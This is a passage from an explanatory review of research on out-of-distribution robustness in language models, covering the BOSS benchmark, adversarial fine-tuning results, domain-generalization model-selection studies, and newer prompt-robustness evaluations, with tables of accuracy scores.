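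A developer who doesn't know how large the shift will be can sometimes collect a few labelled examples from the new domain. Kostin and colleagues calculate how many are enough for linear regression. Their example is predicting skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones, where one symptom's link to cancer changes and another's may not. Using only the causes of cancer is safe, but adding the second symptom is better if its link to cancer is stable.

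The number of labelled examples needed to choose between such candidates grows as 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in their prediction error on the new domain. Large structural shifts tend to produce large differences, so a handful of labels can be enough. When Δ is too small for the sample, no algorithm can reliably pick the better candidate, but the wrong choice then adds little error. These results assume that the developer already has plausible candidates and enough training data, and Kostin and colleagues did not test them on text.

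### Natural shifts between language datasets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, 2023) built BOSS, a benchmark that tests language models on naturally occurring distribution shifts. It covers five tasks, each with one large training dataset and three out-of-distribution datasets from other sources. To find hard shifts, they trained a model on each task's training dataset, then looked for datasets that covered different subject matter and caused the largest drops in the model's score.

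Their search shows that a natural shift can be mild. Google's T5 model, trained on Amazon reviews, scored 90.94% on new Amazon reviews and 89.25% on Yelp reviews, a drop of less than two points. Yu and colleagues' data-source benchmark also draws on Amazon and Yelp, but it adds a planted cue, and standard fine-tuning lost more than half of its score when that cue reversed.

Yuan and colleagues therefore left Yelp out and chose harder datasets. On DynaSent, which contains sentences selected or written to fool sentiment models, the same T5 model scored only 47.38%. DynaSent and Yelp were the closest pair of all the sentiment datasets they considered, by a standard measure of similarity in meaning, so subject matter can't explain the difference in scores. Such a drop may be due more to harder sentences than to a spurious feature, in which case removing spurious features would recover only part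 of it.

They compared standard fine-tuning with five methods meant to improve robustness. These were random word edits, adversarial training (FreeLB), two changes to the loss function, and an ensemble of models. FreeLB, which trains the model on small worst-case changes to its word vectors, was the most effective. The OOD columns below average the three datasets for each task:

| Task | Standard, ID | FreeLB, ID | Standard, OOD | FreeLB, OOD | Share of the loss recovered |
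|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.94 | 91.39 | 57.48 | 57.49 | 0% |
| Toxic comments | 87.15 | 85.63 | 63.36 | 64.58 | 5% |
| Inference | 89.40 | 89.83 | 45.52 | 46.88 | 3% |
| Named entities | 79.89 | 80.08 | 54.19 | 55.09 | 4% |
| Question answering | 93.14 | 93.51 | 50.81 | 51.89 | 3% |

The best method recovers at most a twentieth of the loss. The gain on toxic comments comes entirely from one adversarial dataset, where standard fine-tuning scores 57.47 and FreeLB scores 63.55. Elsewhere in the paper, standard fine-tuning scores 50.67 on the same dataset, so the baseline varies by more than the gain.

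BOSS shows that standard fine-tuning is hard to beat on natural shifts. It does not show that causal methods fail on them, because Yuan and colleagues excluded those methods, reasoning that researchers typically use them when data are scarce. CFT's gains on planted cues are little evidence of how it would perform on natural shifts.

### How ID and OOD scores move together

Yuan and colleagues also varied the size of the model, the length of training, the amount of data and the number of trainable parameters, to see whether a better ID score brings a better OOD score. They found three common patterns:

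- In sentiment analysis, named-entity recognition and most of the toxic-comment tests, OOD scores rose in a straight line with ID scores, but more slowly, so the gap widened as models improved.
- In question answering, OOD scores rose slowly at first and then much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn the spurious cues first and the task itself later.
- In natural language inference, OOD scores mostly fell before they rose. Here the likely distraction is a cue such as word overlap, which a mid-sized model learns to use and a stronger one learns to ignore.

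The one clear exception was the adversarial set of toxic comments, on which models got steadily worse as their ID scores improved.

The straight-line pattern between ID and OOD scores is a reason to discount OOD gains that come with ID gains. The OOD gains from CAT and Causal Prompting often came with ID gains. A fairer test would compare each method with a standard model that has the same ID score, such as one trained on more data.

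The choice of model made a larger difference than robust training did. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, given a few Amazon examples in its prompt, scored 87.75 on Amazon reviews and averaged 72.50 on the three OOD sentiment sets, 15 points above the fine-tuned T5. One plausible reason is that it never trained on the Amazon labels and so had less chance to learn cues specific to them. On named entities, however, it averaged 43.68 out of distribution, compared with 54.19 for standard fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues warn that these models may have seen the test data in pretraining. The scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023, but contamination is just as much a problem for newer models.

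### How tuning and selection shrink the gains

A method can also look better than it is because its developers tuned it more carefully than the baseline. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested this on images in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They compared standard training with eight alternatives, using the same network architectures, data augmentation and number of attempts to find good settings for each. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

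With a larger network and careful tuning, standard training beat the best published results on all four datasets where the researchers compared them. On PACS, which mixes photographs with cartoons, sketches and paintings, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. The researchers don't take this as a refutation of the earlier methods, which might also improve with a larger network and careful tuning.

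They also compared three ways of choosing the final settings. A developer can use held-out data from the training domains, can hold out each training domain in turn, or can look at the test domain, which is not possible in practice. All the scores below are OOD accuracies, and the averages cover seven datasets:

| Data used to choose the settings | Standard, average | Best alternative, average | Standard, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
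|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No alternative beats standard training by a full point on average. The rule for choosing settings has a larger effect, changing the average for standard training by up to five points. On Colored MNIST, IRM beats standard training by almost 12 points if the researcher can use the test domain to choose settings, but it has no advantage when the choice relies on ordinary validation data.

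As in the CFT experiments, models that use a cue from the training data score higher on validation data with the same cue. Choosing models by validation score therefore tends to discard the ones that IRM is supposed to find. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

### Evaluations of newer language models

Results for fine-tuned language models also depend on the fine-tuning method. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) contrasts two sets of earlier findings. Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that adding a new, randomly initialised classifier to a pretrained model and training both can distort the model's features and reduce OOD accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues (2023) and Yang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models generalised well, but they phrased the task as text for the model to complete, which needs no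 new classifier. The new classifier could therefore cause part of the accuracy loss that a causal method recovers, and rephrasing the task might recover it with less effort. The 2025 paper also criticises earlier rankings of models across OOD test sets for not controlling for ID performance or for the size and quality of the pretrained model.

*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) avoids some of these problems. It compares training strategies on two Llama and two Qwen models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and uses LoRA for the two largest. Each model is trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 more from types of task it has not seen. The study tunes the learning rate separately for each combination of model and loss function, so that no strategy does worse just because its learning rate was poorly chosen. It also starts from base models, so that earlier instruction tuning can't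 account for the differences.

However, these tests change the wording or structure of the prompt while leaving the link between a cue and the label unchanged. A model could give the same answer to every phrasing of "Is this review positive?" and still base that answer on the name of the site.
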